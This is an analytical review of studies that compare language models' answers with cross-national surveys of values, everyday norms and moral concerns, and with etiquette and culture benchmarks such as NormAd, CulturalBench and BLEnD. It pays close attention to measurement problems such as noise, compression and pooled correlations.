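The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42%) of the 117 pairs for which Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on only two, so a more capable model isn't necessarily steadier. The count is on the high side because Nguyen and Ahmad added the sources of noise together, deliberately, to get an upper bound, whereas independent sources partly cancel out. Taking the square root of the summed squares instead would give Phi3-Mini a ratio of 0.95 on the same question, and it would pass. The noise for Claude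 Sonnet 4.6 is understated, because Anthropic's interface gave them no way to vary the random seed and they recorded its variation between runs as zero.

Tone alone could shift a model's position on the map. The largest shift was 2.41 units, for Mistral-7B, and the smallest was 0.11, for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the largest shift as comparable to the distance between countries. It may not be measured in the same units as the 4.10 between GPT-4o and Jordan on Tao and colleagues' map, because Nguyen and Ahmad built their map from the averages of 88 countries, whereas Tao and colleagues used individual people's answers.

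Wording also mattered. To get around one model's refusals, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own phrase, "How important is God in your life?" With the new wording, the median ratio for that question rose from 0.95 to 1.45.

### What the noise does and doesn't undermine

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, although most claims about cultural bias compare models with countries. Suppose that national averages on a ten-point question run from 2 to 8, and that twelve models all answer between 8 and 9, with a standard deviation of 0.4. A model whose answers vary by 0.6 would have a ratio of 1.5 and fail, even though its answers would be easy to distinguish from those of the country at 2. The more closely the models agree, the worse they score on this measure, even if they agree on an extreme position.

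The 42% figure is therefore a reason to doubt claims such as "Claude's values are more secular than GPT-4o's". It doesn't show that 42% of the answers are too noisy to tell a Western country from a non-Western one. To test that, a researcher would divide the noise by the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did with their 0.114.

Nguyen and Ahmad's own results support Tao and colleagues' broader claim. When the tone was neutral, every model they could place fell in the self-expressive half of the map, which begins at zero on the horizontal axis. A country with average answers would be at 0.38, and the lowest of the ten models was at 0.88. Mistral-7B was at 3.66, so even a shift of 2.41 units directly towards survival values would have left it well inside the self-expressive half. On average, the friendly and combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression.

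This is good evidence for a shared lean, but the ten models aren't independent, since three belong to the Qwen family and two are versions of GPT-4o. All the questions were in English. Two of the twelve models couldn't be given a position because they refused to answer some questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B wouldn't rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model tuned for Arabic, wouldn't answer the question about national pride. Developers are most likely to train models to avoid the questions that divide countries most sharply.

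The cause of the lean is less clear. Tao and colleagues suggest the training text, the English prompts or the values of US developers. Nguyen and Ahmad doubt that the training text is the cause, because the Chinese models also lean towards self-expression and the Arabic model didn't move towards Arab countries. Both points are weak evidence, since Chinese developers also train on large amounts of English text and a model without a position can't show movement. The lean may also come from deliberate training. GPT-4o and three other models gave homosexuality the highest possible rating almost regardless of wording. A company that trains its chatbot not to disparage gay people would get this result wherever its training text came from.

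### Differences within countries

A comparison with national averages can't show which people within a country a model resembles. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, compared ten models with 50,116 individual respondents to the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which covered 29 European countries and Israel. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

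The researchers started with 47 survey questions on values and opinions. They asked each model every question 20 times in English, without giving it a role, requested a whole number on the survey's scale, and used its most common reply. They dropped eight questions that at least one model never answered, most of which were about controversial topics or particular institutions.

Wightman and colleagues score a model against one person on one question by dividing the gap between their answers by the number of options and subtracting the result from 1. If a respondent answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale could never score below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, the two models with the highest overall scores, tend to answer at the midpoint, so their lead is poor evidence that they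 reflect Europeans' values better. Comparisons between groups of people are more informative. Wightman and colleagues checked whether some groups' habit of choosing extreme answers could explain the gaps, and found that it didn't account for the main ones.

Swedes had the highest average score and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under half a step per question on a five-point scale. Tao and colleagues also found northern European countries in the lead, using a different survey, models and prompt. Together, the two studies support a Western lean more strongly than either map does alone.

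Within countries, the models' answers were closer to those of people with more education, higher incomes and white-collar jobs. People who felt most comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher for similarity to the models than those who felt least comfortable. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslim and Eastern Orthodox respondents, and women scored only 0.01 higher than men.

Differences in who writes on the internet don't neatly explain these results. People who spend the most time online scored above average, but so did those who spend the least, and people living on farms or in the countryside scored higher than people in big cities. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and gay rights may explain some of the gaps by religion and sex, since the models either refuse such questions or answer in favour of equal rights.

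To check whether Sweden is ahead simply because it has more graduates and fewer religious people, the researchers reweighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation between countries fell from 0.032 to 0.029.

For most models, country alone explained between 15% and 22% of the variation in individual scores, at least as much as all 15 personal characteristics together. Country and characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, depending on the model. More than half of the variation is therefore between people who match on everything the researchers recorded. Even if a model's answers matched the average for well-educated Swedes, they would still differ from those of many well-educated Swedes.

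How much country matters also depends on what counts as a value. Twenty-one of the questions come from a questionnaire about general priorities, in which respondents say how much they resemble a person described in a sentence or two. On those questions alone, country explained much less for most models, and usually less than personal characteristics did. Country mattered more when the questions also covered opinions on topics such as European unification, climate change and adoption by gay couples. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to such questions may reflect a country's current politics and media as much as its deeper values. Because the survey includes no Americans, it can't show whether the models are closer to Swedes than to people in the United States.

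## Model estimates of everyday norms in 90 societies and moral values in 48 nations

You can know that Swedes are secular and tolerant without knowing whether they mind a stranger singing on the bus. Value surveys rarely ask about everyday behaviour like this, so Eriksson and colleagues tested models against the Global Study of Everyday Norms. Its 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, including arguing, crying, eating, flirting and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a library and a party (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025, *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*).

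For each scenario and each of the 90 societies, Eriksson and colleagues told a model to imagine people from that society rating the scenario from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The model had to estimate the average rating and reply with only a number. The researchers ran each prompt five times and averaged the answers.

They first tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and predicted from its results that models would understate the differences between societies and would rank societies more accurately on behaviours that people find vulgar. They registered both predictions before testing GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both held for all three models.

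Within a single society, the models' estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87 across the 150 scenarios. In the average society, Claude Opus 4.6's estimates were closer to the survey averages than 82% of respondents' own ratings were. For the other three models, the figure was 46% to 58%. This fits an earlier study by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, in which six models estimated American norms in 555 scenarios and clearly beat the average of 320 people.

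Much of this success needs no knowledge of any particular society, so the comparison between societies is the harder test.

### The size and the pattern of differences

A model can be wrong about how much societies differ, or about which ones are stricter. Suppose people in three societies rate flirting at work, and two models estimate each society's average rating.

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression | Correlation |
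|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | +1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 ranks the societies correctly by strictness but underestimates how much they differ. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but puts the societies in the wrong order, rating the strictest as the most relaxed.

All four real models did badly on both measures.

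| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation within a society | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Random noise in small samples makes societies look more different than they are and weakens correlations. After correcting for it, Eriksson and colleagues still found compression of 0.47 to 0.54 and correlations of 0.26 to 0.40. The models also understated the differences when the researchers used a scale from 0 to 100 or asked directly how appropriate the behaviour was in the named society. Most of the respondents were students, but asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general hardly helped. The amount of compression depends on the societies included. It was milder,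 at 0.53 to 0.68, in a subset of 26 societies and 120 scenarios.

Within each society, the models spread their ratings of the 150 scenarios 1.33 to 1.58 times as widely as the respondents did, so a tendency to give moderate ratings can't explain the compression.

Compression isn't always a mistake, though. A forecaster who knows little about how societies differ will make smaller errors by staying near the average. If *c* is the compression and *r* the correlation across societies, a model's squared error about the differences is

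1 + *c*² − 2*cr*,

where 1 is the error of a model that gives every society the same rating. (This leaves aside any error in the overall average for the scenario.) The error is smallest when *c* equals *r*. GPT-5's correlation is 0.27, so its best compression would be about 0.27, and its actual 0.49 is too high. Stretching its estimates to match the spread in the survey would make them worse.

With the averages from the table, the formula gives an error of 0.98 for GPT-5, 0.91 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.6. This calculation is rough because compression and correlation vary between scenarios. It suggests that the models' adjustments for each society make their estimates little more accurate than giving every society the same rating would. The weak correlations therefore seem to me the more serious finding.

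Some of the differences between societies in the survey may come from inattentive respondents rather than from norms. Only 61% of respondents passed an attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. Random answers on this scale average zero. If attentive people everywhere rate arguing at a funeral at −2, a society where 10% of respondents answer at random will average −1.8, and one where 40% do will average −1.2. A model that gave both societies the same rating would then appear to miss a difference in norms that doesn't exist. The correction for sampling noise wouldn't remove this effect.

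The effect is probably smaller than in this example, because the check relied on an instruction buried in a paragraph, and people who missed it could still have rated the scenarios honestly. Rerunning the comparison with only the respondents who passed would show how large the effect is.

### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models estimated the pattern much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey at 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but at 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The ranking of behaviours by accuracy was similar across all four models.

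The survey asked people what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as its main problem, with "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense" among the options. The more often people chose "vulgar" for a behaviour, the better the models ranked the societies. Ranking is also easier for scenarios that divide societies more, but with this held constant, the correlation between vulgarity and the models' accuracy was still 0.48 to 0.54. The other two concerns had no comparable correlation with accuracy. However, there were only 15 behaviours, so a few could account for much of this result.

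Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, which gives models more to learn from. A simpler explanation is that a model can guess a society's view of kissing from how conservative the society is. In the survey, societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general theory that a norm depends on the kind of concern a behaviour raises and how sensitive the society is to that concern. If so, knowing that a country is religious would help a model estimate the norm for kissing in a park, but not for reading a newspaper there.

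### More and less developed societies

The models made smaller errors for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues measured development with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. They first removed any general tendency of a model to rate a society as too strict or too lenient. The remaining error correlated with development at −0.52 to −0.77 across the 85 societies with an index value.

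Most of this seemingly strong evidence that models know rich countries better disappeared when the researchers controlled for how unusual a society's ratings were compared with other societies' and how widely its average ratings ranged over the 150 scenarios. With both controls in the regression, development had a small effect for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and no clear effect for the other two models.

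The range of a society's ratings probably matters because the models exaggerate the contrast between scenarios. If a model rates the worst scenario at −2 and the best at +2, its estimates for those scenarios will be right for a society that uses the same range but a full point off for one that only goes from −1 to +1. More developed societies tend to use a wider range, so the models' estimates fit them better even if the models know no more about them. But development and range correlate at 0.71, which makes their effects hard to separate, so adjusting for range may also have removed some real difference in knowledge.

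Another comparison suggests that the models aren't simply more accurate for Western societies. The researchers calculated how much of each society's departure from the world average the models reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The figure was 0.18 to 0.29 for Western societies and 0.26 to 0.44 for Asian ones, and it was higher for Asia in every model. Western societies depart less from the average, so noise may lower their figures more. Even so, the models seem to capture little of what makes a particular Western society distinctive.

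### Local languages and earlier years

The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in local languages. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated the task in a language used in the original survey, covering 16 societies and 30 scenarios.

| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
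| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The differences between societies grew, but the models' average error fell by only 0.02 to 0.11 points. For three of the four models, the fall was too small to rule out chance.

Some of the extra variation may come from the languages. A model might use the rating scale differently in Turkish than in German, which would make its estimates for Turkey and Germany differ without reflecting knowledge of either country. To check this, the researchers asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four languages. Switching from English to each society's own language nearly doubled the spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates but did not bring the estimated differences closer to the surveyed ones. The differences estimated by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1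 Pro did come somewhat closer, but with only four societies, neither improvement was statistically clear.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a cleaner comparison, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers compared each model's estimated differences between the two countries with those in the survey. A slope of 1 would mean that the model recovered the full difference, and 0 that it recovered none. The slopes were −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so the models recovered little or none of the difference. The survey left out the kissing questions in Saudi Arabia, which removed the behaviour the models usually estimate best, but the failure is still striking because the two countries have such different histories and laws.

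The models also did poorly at estimating how norms had changed. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate the ratings people would have given twenty years earlier and compared the results with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Norms had become more permissive in 56% of the scenarios, so always guessing "more permissive" would have scored 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the direction right in 65% of scenarios, but the other three models were right in only 46% to 52%.

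### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios without naming a society. They then compared each model's default ratings with its ratings for the 90 named societies. The United States was the closest match for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Australia was the closest for Claude Opus 4.6, at an average distance of 0.16 points, followed by the United States at 0.17. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also among the closest.

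The United States was not typical in the models' estimates, so this result did not arise simply because any general answer would be close to the US one. When the 90 societies were ranked by how close each model's estimates for them were to the average of the others, the United States came between 40th and 81st.

The models' default ratings were closer to their own ratings for the United States than to Americans' survey ratings, which ranked between 4th and 24th among the 90 societies in closeness to the defaults. Someone who compared the defaults only with the survey could therefore miss that the models default to the United States. Comparing them only with the models' other answers could lead to the wrong conclusion that the models reproduce American norms.

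This default makes little difference to the ratings because GPT-5's estimates vary little between societies. Its default was 0.11 points from its American estimates and 0.19 from its average over all societies, while its typical error against the survey was 0.87. Defaulting to one country's tax deadline matters much more, because deadlines differ between countries.

The results may not hold for newer models. Eriksson and colleagues used GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 to help edit the paper but did not test them.

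### Moral values in 48 nations

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues gave models a similar task about moral values. Their main data came from a questionnaire on six moral concerns. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) uses the same questionnaire, describes it as 36 statements long, and defines the concerns as follows:

| Concern | What it covers |
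|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical harm to others |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes |
| Proportionality | Rewards in line with merit or contribution |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others |
| Authority | Deference to legitimate authorities and defence of traditions |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination |

The journalist Dolan (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*. The researchers had answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, which they weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate every statement from 1 to 5, and repeated each question ten times. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMa models and Google's Gemini Pro.

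The models overestimated overall moral concern in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern for care and authority in Western countries, and they underestimated concern for equality and purity in most countries, particularly less Western ones. In UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail says the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are".

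The researchers measured the model's total error for each country by treating the six averages as coordinates and calculating the straight-line distance between the model's estimates and the survey results. A model that was half a point off on every concern would be √(6 × 0.5²) = 1.22 away, whether its estimates were too high or too low. The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), an abstract for a conference talk, also singles out the Middle East.

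The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral values in the non-Western countries. They also made large errors for non-Western populations when the researchers tested them on a different theory of morality, using data from 63 countries, so neither the prompt language nor this questionnaire fully explains the result.

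The main survey was online, so its respondents may be more educated and internationally connected than other people in their countries. This would probably make their answers more Western, so it is unlikely to have created the gap.

Whether "stereotyping" is the right word depends on how the errors arise. Suppose the true level of moral concern is 3.0 in the United States and 4.0 in Nigeria. A model that estimates 3.3 for the United States and 3.7 for Nigeria overestimates the first and underestimates the second, but it still ranks Nigeria higher, so it has only compressed the difference. A model that estimates 3.7 for the United States and 3.3 for Nigeria errs in the same directions but also reverses the order, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a stereotype.

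Compression, where a model pulls its estimates for every country towards the middle, plausibly explains at least part of the result. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports that the researchers who developed the questionnaire found purity was the concern most strongly related to cultural differences, and that people in less WEIRD societies endorsed it more. Compression would therefore make a model underestimate purity most in those societies. It can't explain the whole result, because compression alone would make the estimates too high in about half of the countries, and the models' estimates were too low in most of them.

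This is compatible with the high correlations for kissing and flirting, even though people's objections to vulgar behaviour are related to purity. Those correlations would be just as high if the model underestimated every society's concern by a full point.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found more selective compression in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They gave GPT-4o-mini the World Values Survey's questions about whether acts such as divorce or tax cheating are justifiable, in the languages each country's respondents had used. They did not ask it to estimate anyone's views, so the differences between countries came only from the language. The model's answers put WEIRD and other countries closer together than the survey data did, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly.

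The effect also varied by subject. The model condemned tax cheating and bribery almost equally in every language, and its answers on abortion and homosexuality clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. On political violence, its answers differed more between countries than people's did. A single figure for compression can hide these differences. GPT-4o-mini is also a small, old model, so the results may not apply to current ones.

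### Why other tests find better agreement

*Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher scores for models' knowledge of moral differences. The study used 19 World Values Survey questions asked in 55 countries and eight Pew survey questions asked in 39. For most models, it compared the probability of sentences such as "In Egypt, divorce is always justifiable" with the probability of their opposites. Many small or older models had correlations with the survey answers near or below zero, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did much better.

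This apparent progress may partly reflect a change in method. The researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed from OpenAI's models, so they asked those models for a number from −1 to +1 instead. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly.

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models with both methods, sentence probabilities and direct ratings. For the direct rating, each model first had to recall the country's norms on the topic, then reason about them and give a number. Direct ratings did better than sentence probabilities for every model, and raised the correlation with the World Values Survey by 0.10 on average. With direct ratings, Claude 3 Opus reached a correlation of 0.90 and GPT-4o reached 0.89.

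Scores from the sentence method seem to depend heavily on the details of the procedure. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.04 on the World Values Survey in the first study and 0.66 in *EvalMORAAL*, although both used sentences of the same form. *EvalMORAAL* replaced two of the five pairs of moral terms and calculated the probabilities somewhat differently. If such changes can move a model from almost no agreement to fairly strong agreement, a low score from this method is poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

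The more important difference from the work on everyday norms is that *EvalMORAAL* pools all 1,045 combinations of country and topic into one correlation. A model can score well on this just by knowing that people condemn stealing more than divorce. In the invented example below, a model gives every country the same answer.

| | Survey, country A | Survey, country B | Survey, country C | Model, all three countries |
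|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Divorce | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

The correlation across all six combinations is 0.96, though the model contains no information about how the countries differ. If the researcher looked at one topic at a time, as Eriksson and colleagues did with their scenarios, the model would get no credit.

In the everyday norms data, GPT-5's estimates correlate with the survey at 0.86 across scenarios within a society, but at 0.27 across societies within a scenario. A pooled correlation, such as the 0.90 in *EvalMORAAL*, combines both comparisons, so it doesn't contradict GPT-5's 0.27.

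The choice of questions probably matters too. *EvalMORAAL* asks about abortion, homosexuality and divorce, which people write about a great deal and on which countries differ widely. Few people write about whether Peruvians mind someone reading a newspaper at a party. The World Values Survey's results have also been public for years, so a model may have learned some of the country averages directly, whereas the Global Study of Everyday Norms only appeared in October 2025. A fair comparison would include both kinds of question and score them in the same way.

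The higher scores are unlikely to come from newer models. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are older than all four models in the everyday norms test, and GPT-4o is one of the models that did poorly in the study of 48 nations. That study used distances and over- or underestimates. Unlike a correlation, these measures penalize a model whose numbers are too high or too low, even when it ranks the countries and topics correctly.

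Despite the high scores, *EvalMORAAL* also found a regional gap, with an average correlation of 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere. This agrees with the findings of Zewail and colleagues, but the size of the gap may partly reflect how much people's answers vary across topics. Where people accept divorce but condemn stealing, the two topics are rated far apart and a model can easily order them. Errors of the same size lower the correlation more where people condemn both, because the ratings are closer together.

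## Test questions on etiquette, customs and local law

Researchers test knowledge of etiquette, customs and local law with questions that have a right answer, because few surveys cover matters such as whether a guest should finish the food, and no survey can establish what a country's law allows. The scores therefore depend on who decides which answers are right. For this, the best-known question sets, all from 2024, relied on a published guide, local people or a language model.

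### Stories about manners

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on etiquette in 75 countries with about 2,600 short stories. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo wrote the stories from etiquette rules in the Cultural Atlas, a website about customs that several Australian organisations launched to educate the Australian public. In one story, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The model must say whether this is acceptable, answering yes, no or neither. For Egypt the right answer is no, because guests there should leave a little food as a sign that the host provided plenty.

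The stories never name a country, but the prompt adds one of three amounts of context. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models, using a corrected release of 2,615 stories.

| Context | What the model reads with Michael's story | Best score in 2024 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Leave a small amount of food on your plate | 87.6% | 92.8% | 89.5% |
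| A value and the country | Appreciation for the host's effort; Egypt | 63% | 71.5% | 62.6% |
| The country alone | Egypt | 56% | 65.3% | 55.9% |

Much of the shortfall in models' scores comes from stories whose right answer is "neither", which is partly why models seem to have learned little about other countries' manners in two years. Rao and colleagues paired each of these stories with an unrelated rule. In a Mexican example, the rule is that you may compliment food whether or not you like it, and in the story Alex shares lunch with a friend who turns up unexpectedly. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it doesn't apply, but someone given only the country would sensibly answer yes, since sharing lunch is kind, and would be marked wrong.

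The correct answer is "neither" for 797 of the 2,615 stories, so a model that never gives that answer can score at most 69.5%. Gemini 3.8 Flash got none of these 797 right when given only the country, so its overall score of 65.3% means it got about 94% of the other stories right (65.3 ÷ 69.5).

Singh and colleagues also made the models choose between yes and no on those other stories. Given only the country, Gemini again averaged about 94% across acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged about 78%, barely above the 76% of Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The researchers ran Luna without step-by-step reasoning but couldn't switch it off in Gemini, so the gap between the two may not reflect a difference in knowledge.

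Models did poorly on "neither" cases partly because they rarely used that answer. When the prompt included the rule, the seven models in the audit recognised 47% of the irrelevant cases on average. This rose to 66% when the prompt also had a sentence that only permitted the answer "neither", and to about 80% when it defined the answer. When the prompt gave only the country, the definition raised the figure by just 12 points, because the models still had to judge the relevance of a rule they hadn't been shown.

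### Why violations are harder

Rao and colleagues found that models did better on stories where people follow a norm than on stories where someone breaks one. The same gap appears in the newer audit, where the seven models, with only the country named, recognised on average 86% of the acceptable stories but 66% of the violations. Five of the seven are small models, which probably widens the gap.

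Rao and colleagues suspect that models tend to agree with whatever they read, but ignorance would produce the same pattern. Most of the stories describe well-meaning people, and a reader who knows nothing about Egypt would see nothing wrong with an empty plate. Such a reader would naturally guess "yes", which is right for every story in which people follow the norm. Stories in which someone breaks the norm are therefore the better test of what a model knows.

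The early models also did worse on gifts than on meals or visits, since gift rules often concern exact numbers and colours. The stronger models did better on English-speaking countries than on those in the cultural map's African-Islamic group.

People did much better than the models of 2024, but the comparison is limited. Two Indian graduate students scored 95.6% when given the rule. Students from India, China and South Korea scored 91.6% when given a value and the country, but on only 12 stories per country. Nobody tested people with the country alone, the condition in which the models did worst.

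### What a guide for Australians can test

A guide written for Australians presumably concentrates on customs that would surprise an Australian, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only each country's dominant customs. Their human checks don't correct for this, because workers from the United States, Mexico and India reviewed 300 of the stories to confirm that they matched the guide, not to check whether the guide was right about Egypt or Japan. The guide is also a public website in English, so models may have trained on it, and a high score could then show that a model remembers the guide.

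When the prompt contains the rule, a model can score well without any cultural knowledge. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, built 9,261 new scenarios from the same guide and sometimes gave the model a false rule. In one scenario, a guest in Indonesia hands over a wrapped present. The guide's rule is to open it later, and the false rule is to open it at once. The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

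| What the prompt contains | Picks the guide's behaviour from two options | Recommends it in free text |
|---|---|---|
| No country and no rule | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| The country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| The country and the true rule | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| The country and a false rule | 29–44% | 16–43% |

The models followed a false rule most of the time, even when they had answered correctly given only the country. To test whether the false rule had erased that knowledge, the researchers blocked the models from using the rule's words while generating an answer. The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers that matched the guide rose from 18% to 58%, almost exactly its score when the prompt contained no rule. The false rule had therefore overridden the model's knowledge without erasing it. The largest of the three models resisted false rules best, and even larger models may resist them better.

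Models can do well on a multiple-choice test of manners without being told the country. In the first row, they picked the right option at least 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Many of the guide's rules, such as not criticising a colleague bluntly, probably sound polite anywhere. Naming the country raised multiple-choice scores by only 6 to 11 points, but free-text scores by 15 to 23. The free-text scores are lower partly because the LLM judges gave credit only for answers fully in line with the guide.

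Free-text tests have also used *NormAd*'s rules. *Cultural Compass* (2026), for example, checks replies from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2 Flash for violations of them. It uses only one reply to each prompt, at settings that make replies vary, so small differences in violation rates between countries could be due to chance.

### One choice or four judgments

Local people can supply customs that no guide mentions. For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to think of customs from their own lives, such as the Singaporean habit of reserving a seat with a packet of tissues. An AI assistant turned each idea into a question with four options. The contributor then tried the question on a language model and could revise it, with suggestions from the software, to make it harder. Five other people from the same place answered each question and could tick several options.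 Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which left 1,696 questions on 45 countries and regions.

The questions come in two forms. In the easy form, the model picks one of the four options.

What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats? Tissues, a book, or one of two other things?

In the hard form, the model gets the question four times, each time with a different option, and has to mark that option true or false. It gets credit only if all four answers are right. Random guessing scores 25% on the easy form and 6.25% on the hard one.

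OpenAI's o1, the best model in the study, scored 89.6% on the easy form and 61.4% on the hard one. Chiu and colleagues argue that models can guess in the easy form by picking whatever they associate with the country. To show this, they used a program that measures how similar two pieces of text are in meaning and always chose the option most similar to the country's name. They got 40.4% right without using the question.

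However, the drop could occur without guessing. If a model gets each true-or-false judgment right 88.5% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in 0.885⁴ = 61% of cases. o1 scored 61% on the hard form and about 88.5% on the easy one. The hard form also requires a different kind of decision. A model can pick the best option just by knowing that chopsticks are more typical of China than forks, but to judge each option separately, it also has to decide whether Chinese people "usually" use a spoon.

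Questions with several right answers were especially difficult. On the hard form, the models averaged 20.9% on these and 49.6% on the rest. There are only 142 such questions, but the gap is large. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models accept the most typical answer and reject others that are also correct.

Chiu and colleagues give the human score as 92.4% on both forms. The identical figures suggest that they calculated it once, from the checkers' answers. If so, the score is high partly because they had already removed the questions on which the checkers disagreed. The writers had also tried to make the questions difficult for a model, which would lower the models' scores. o1's score of 61.4% is therefore not an estimate of the share of the world's customs that it knows.

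Later scores aren't always on the same scale. In *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025) had a model ask and answer one or two questions before it decided. This raised its score from 64.7% to 67.6% on the hard form of an earlier version with 1,227 questions, and from 70.5% to 72.1% on *NormAd* without the "neither" stories. The model appears to be an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and a similar Llama scored 36.0% in the original study. Borah and colleagues probably gave credit for each true-or-false judgment, so their 67.6% shouldn't count as progress beyond o1.

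### The same questions for every country

In *CulturalBench*, the models averaged 57.9% on questions about North America and 37.8% on those about the Middle East. Part of that gap could come from the questions, because people in different places wrote about different topics. Food made up 39% of the questions from Italy, and religion made up 24% of those from Israel.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using the same 500 questions for 16 countries and regions. One question asks for a common snack for preschool children. Local people proposed the questions, and the researchers removed any that made sense in only one place. Five people from each place then wrote short answers in their own words. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs.

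| Place and language of the questions | Average score of the models |
|---|---|
| United States, English | 79% |
| Spain, Spanish | 69% |
| Iran, Persian | 51% |
| North Korea, Korean | 42% |
| Northern Nigeria, Hausa | 21% |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 12% |

These scores reflect both knowledge of a place and command of its language. The models did better in English than in Amharic, Sundanese or Azerbaijani, but on questions about Spanish- and Chinese-speaking places, they did better in the local language than in English. Language can't explain the whole gap between places, though, because the 16 places ranked in much the same order on a multiple-choice version in English.

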